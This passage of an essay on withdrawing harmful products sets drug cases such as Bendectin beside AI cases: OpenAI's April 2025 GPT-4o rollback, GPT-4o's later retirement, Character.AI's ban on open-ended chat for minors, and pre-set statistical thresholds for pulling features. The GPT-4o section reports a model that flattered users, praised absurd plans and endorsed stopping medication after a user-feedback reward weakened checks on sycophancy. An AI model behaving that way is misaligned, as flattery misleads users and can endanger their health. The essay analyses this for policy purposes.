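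The FDA determined in 1983, and again in 1999, that the drug had not left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness, but the agency could not make a company sell it. American women had no approved drug for this condition for thirty years, until the same combination of doxylamine and vitamin B6 returned as Diclegis in April 2013, after a new placebo-controlled trial.

A later study, *In utero exposure to antiemetic and risk of adult-onset colorectal cancer*, followed 18,751 people born to Californian mothers in the 1960s or just before, typically for about 50 years. The 1,014 whose mothers took Bendectin had roughly three times the usual rate of bowel cancer. That figure rests on only about a dozen cases, and the researchers suspect dicyclomine, an ingredient the present pill does not contain. The finding justifies further study but does not vindicate the lawsuits, which were about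 birth defects. It does show that whether one illness becomes less common after a product is withdrawn is evidence only about whether the product caused that illness.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the updated model praising absurd business plans and endorsing decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

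On 2 May, OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong. During training, it had added a reward based on whether users gave replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This weakened the influence of another reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, the standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impression against favourable results, and it decided to release the update.

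OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates first, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if nobody could measure them perfectly. This is a sensible change, but OpenAI itself decides which problems are serious enough to block a release.

Three days is far shorter than the time taken to withdraw any drug in Onakpoya and colleagues' review. But this harm was visible in single replies, which anyone could copy and post. If the update had made people a little more isolated after a year of use, no single reply would have shown it. The user trial had the same weakness as a short trial of bromide, because it measured how much people liked the product at first.

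#### Taking the old model away

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day, without notice. Many users protested. Some said they had lost a friend, and others said the new model was worse for their writing. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

On its second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI kept to its schedule despite renewed protests. It announced the withdrawal on 29 January 2026 and removed the model on 13 February. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that figure understates how many people wanted it, because most users had no paid subscription and could not choose it.

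The protests are evidence of attachment, which Kirk and colleagues also found among people who had talked to a friendly chatbot for a month. But the protests don't show whether the model was harming the people who missed it, because people would have been upset whether they had lost a real comfort or a bad influence.

OpenAI could have learned more by removing GPT-4o in stages, from a randomly chosen half of the model's regular users in February and from the rest in May. Surveys of both groups between those dates would have shown whether people slept better, saw more of their friends or felt worse without it. OpenAI would have had to keep running an old model for three more months.

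### Character.AI and minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day at first and lowered the limit in steps. They could still use the service to make videos and stories.

Families had sued the company over the deaths of teenage users, and regulators had been asking questions. The withdrawal was a precaution, and the company did not claim to have proof that its chats harmed minors in general. By the same reasoning as for a sedative for everyday nervousness, the decision required much less than proof, because most teenagers lose little if they cannot chat with a fictional character.

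The gradual reduction resembles how doctors take patients off sedatives, although four weeks may be short for a teenager who has talked to the same character every day for a year. The ban also depends on knowing who is under 18. If an age check wrongly passes one minor in ten, those who get through will probably include some of the most determined users. Minors who are blocked can ask a general-purpose chatbot to play the same character. To learn whether the ban helped, researchers would have to follow the teenagers who left, because Character.AI's records of them end when they leave.

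### Why some AI can be withdrawn quickly and some cannot

A drug company that withdraws a tablet has to get it out of warehouses, shops and bathroom cabinets. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so OpenAI can switch every user to another model. It can also keep the old version and bring it back if the replacement is worse. The main delay comes from businesses that have built their own products on a model and need time to test another.

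A company can easily change a model without outsiders knowing, so a study of the model's effects may mix two versions. Onakpoya and colleagues could date drug withdrawals because regulators had published them. A public log would let researchers date changes to chatbots in the same way.

None of this applies to open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can download the weights and run the model without the maker's help. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day because the team had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. By then other people had copies, and some put them back online.

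A maker can stop offering the download, warn users and publish a better version. Large websites can refuse to host the old version. These steps reduce use, but they cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. Any safety test that could lead to a withdrawal therefore has to happen before release, when it is too early to observe a slow harm in users.

Open weights also have advantages. Nobody can take the model away from a person who depends on it, and researchers can study it closely and adjust it, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama-3.1-70B.

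### Thresholds fixed in advance

Once a product is popular, its maker has a reason to call each piece of evidence of harm inconclusive. One remedy is to agree beforehand on what evidence will lead to what action. Drug trials often work this way. An independent board reviews the results while the trial is running, using guidelines set at the start for when to consider stopping. The heart-rhythm trial of 1989 ended early through this process.

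A rule for a chatbot would have to specify the harm, the comparison group, the dates of the checks, the action and the person who decides. In the earlier example, a year-long trial of a memory feature with 1.64 million people in each group, a harmful feature would cause about 164 extra mental-health crises. The company could commit to two steps.

| Extra crises in the group with the feature | Action | Chance of this if the feature is harmless | Chance if it causes 164 extra |
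| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 116 or more | Stop giving it to new users and investigate | 2% | 79% |
| 177 or more | Remove it for everyone | 0.1% | 41% |

A badly chosen threshold will remove useful products. Suppose companies test 1,000 features this way and 20 of them do harm of this size. The lower threshold will flag about 16 of the 20, but also about 21 of the 980 harmless ones, so more than half of the pauses will be mistakes. The higher threshold will remove only about one harmless feature, but it will miss 12 of the harmful ones. Since no threshold avoids both errors, it makes sense to attach a mild, reversible action to the lower one and keep removal for the higher one.

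The rule should also count benefits. If a memory feature prevents more crises among isolated people than it causes in others, it should stay, perhaps with a restriction for those it harms. The threshold should also depend on a comparison between groups. A rule that withdrew Bendectin after a certain number of affected babies or lawsuits would have removed the drug even faster.

A threshold can also be set for the wrong harm. In 1970 the worry about brominated oil was heart damage, and the oil would have passed a rule based on that before anyone looked closely at its effects on the thyroid. OpenAI's April 2025 update did well on the company's metrics because none of them measured sycophancy. Someone must therefore be free to act on evidence of harms that the rule does not cover.

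The simplest threshold for withdrawing a product sold under temporary permission is a date. If the FDA had kept to its original three years, companies using brominated oil would have had to produce good studies by 1973 or stop. Such a deadline suits an additive with ready substitutes. It would be dangerous for an old, cheap medicine that no company has a reason to study, because patients could lose it only because nobody paid for the research. A government would have to fund studies of such medicines.

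The rule should also specify how a product can return. Bendectin left the US market in 1983, and although the FDA later found that it had not been withdrawn for safety reasons, no company brought it back for thirty years. A chatbot maker can restore a feature within a day of an investigation clearing it, provided the company has agreed beforehand what findings would clear it.
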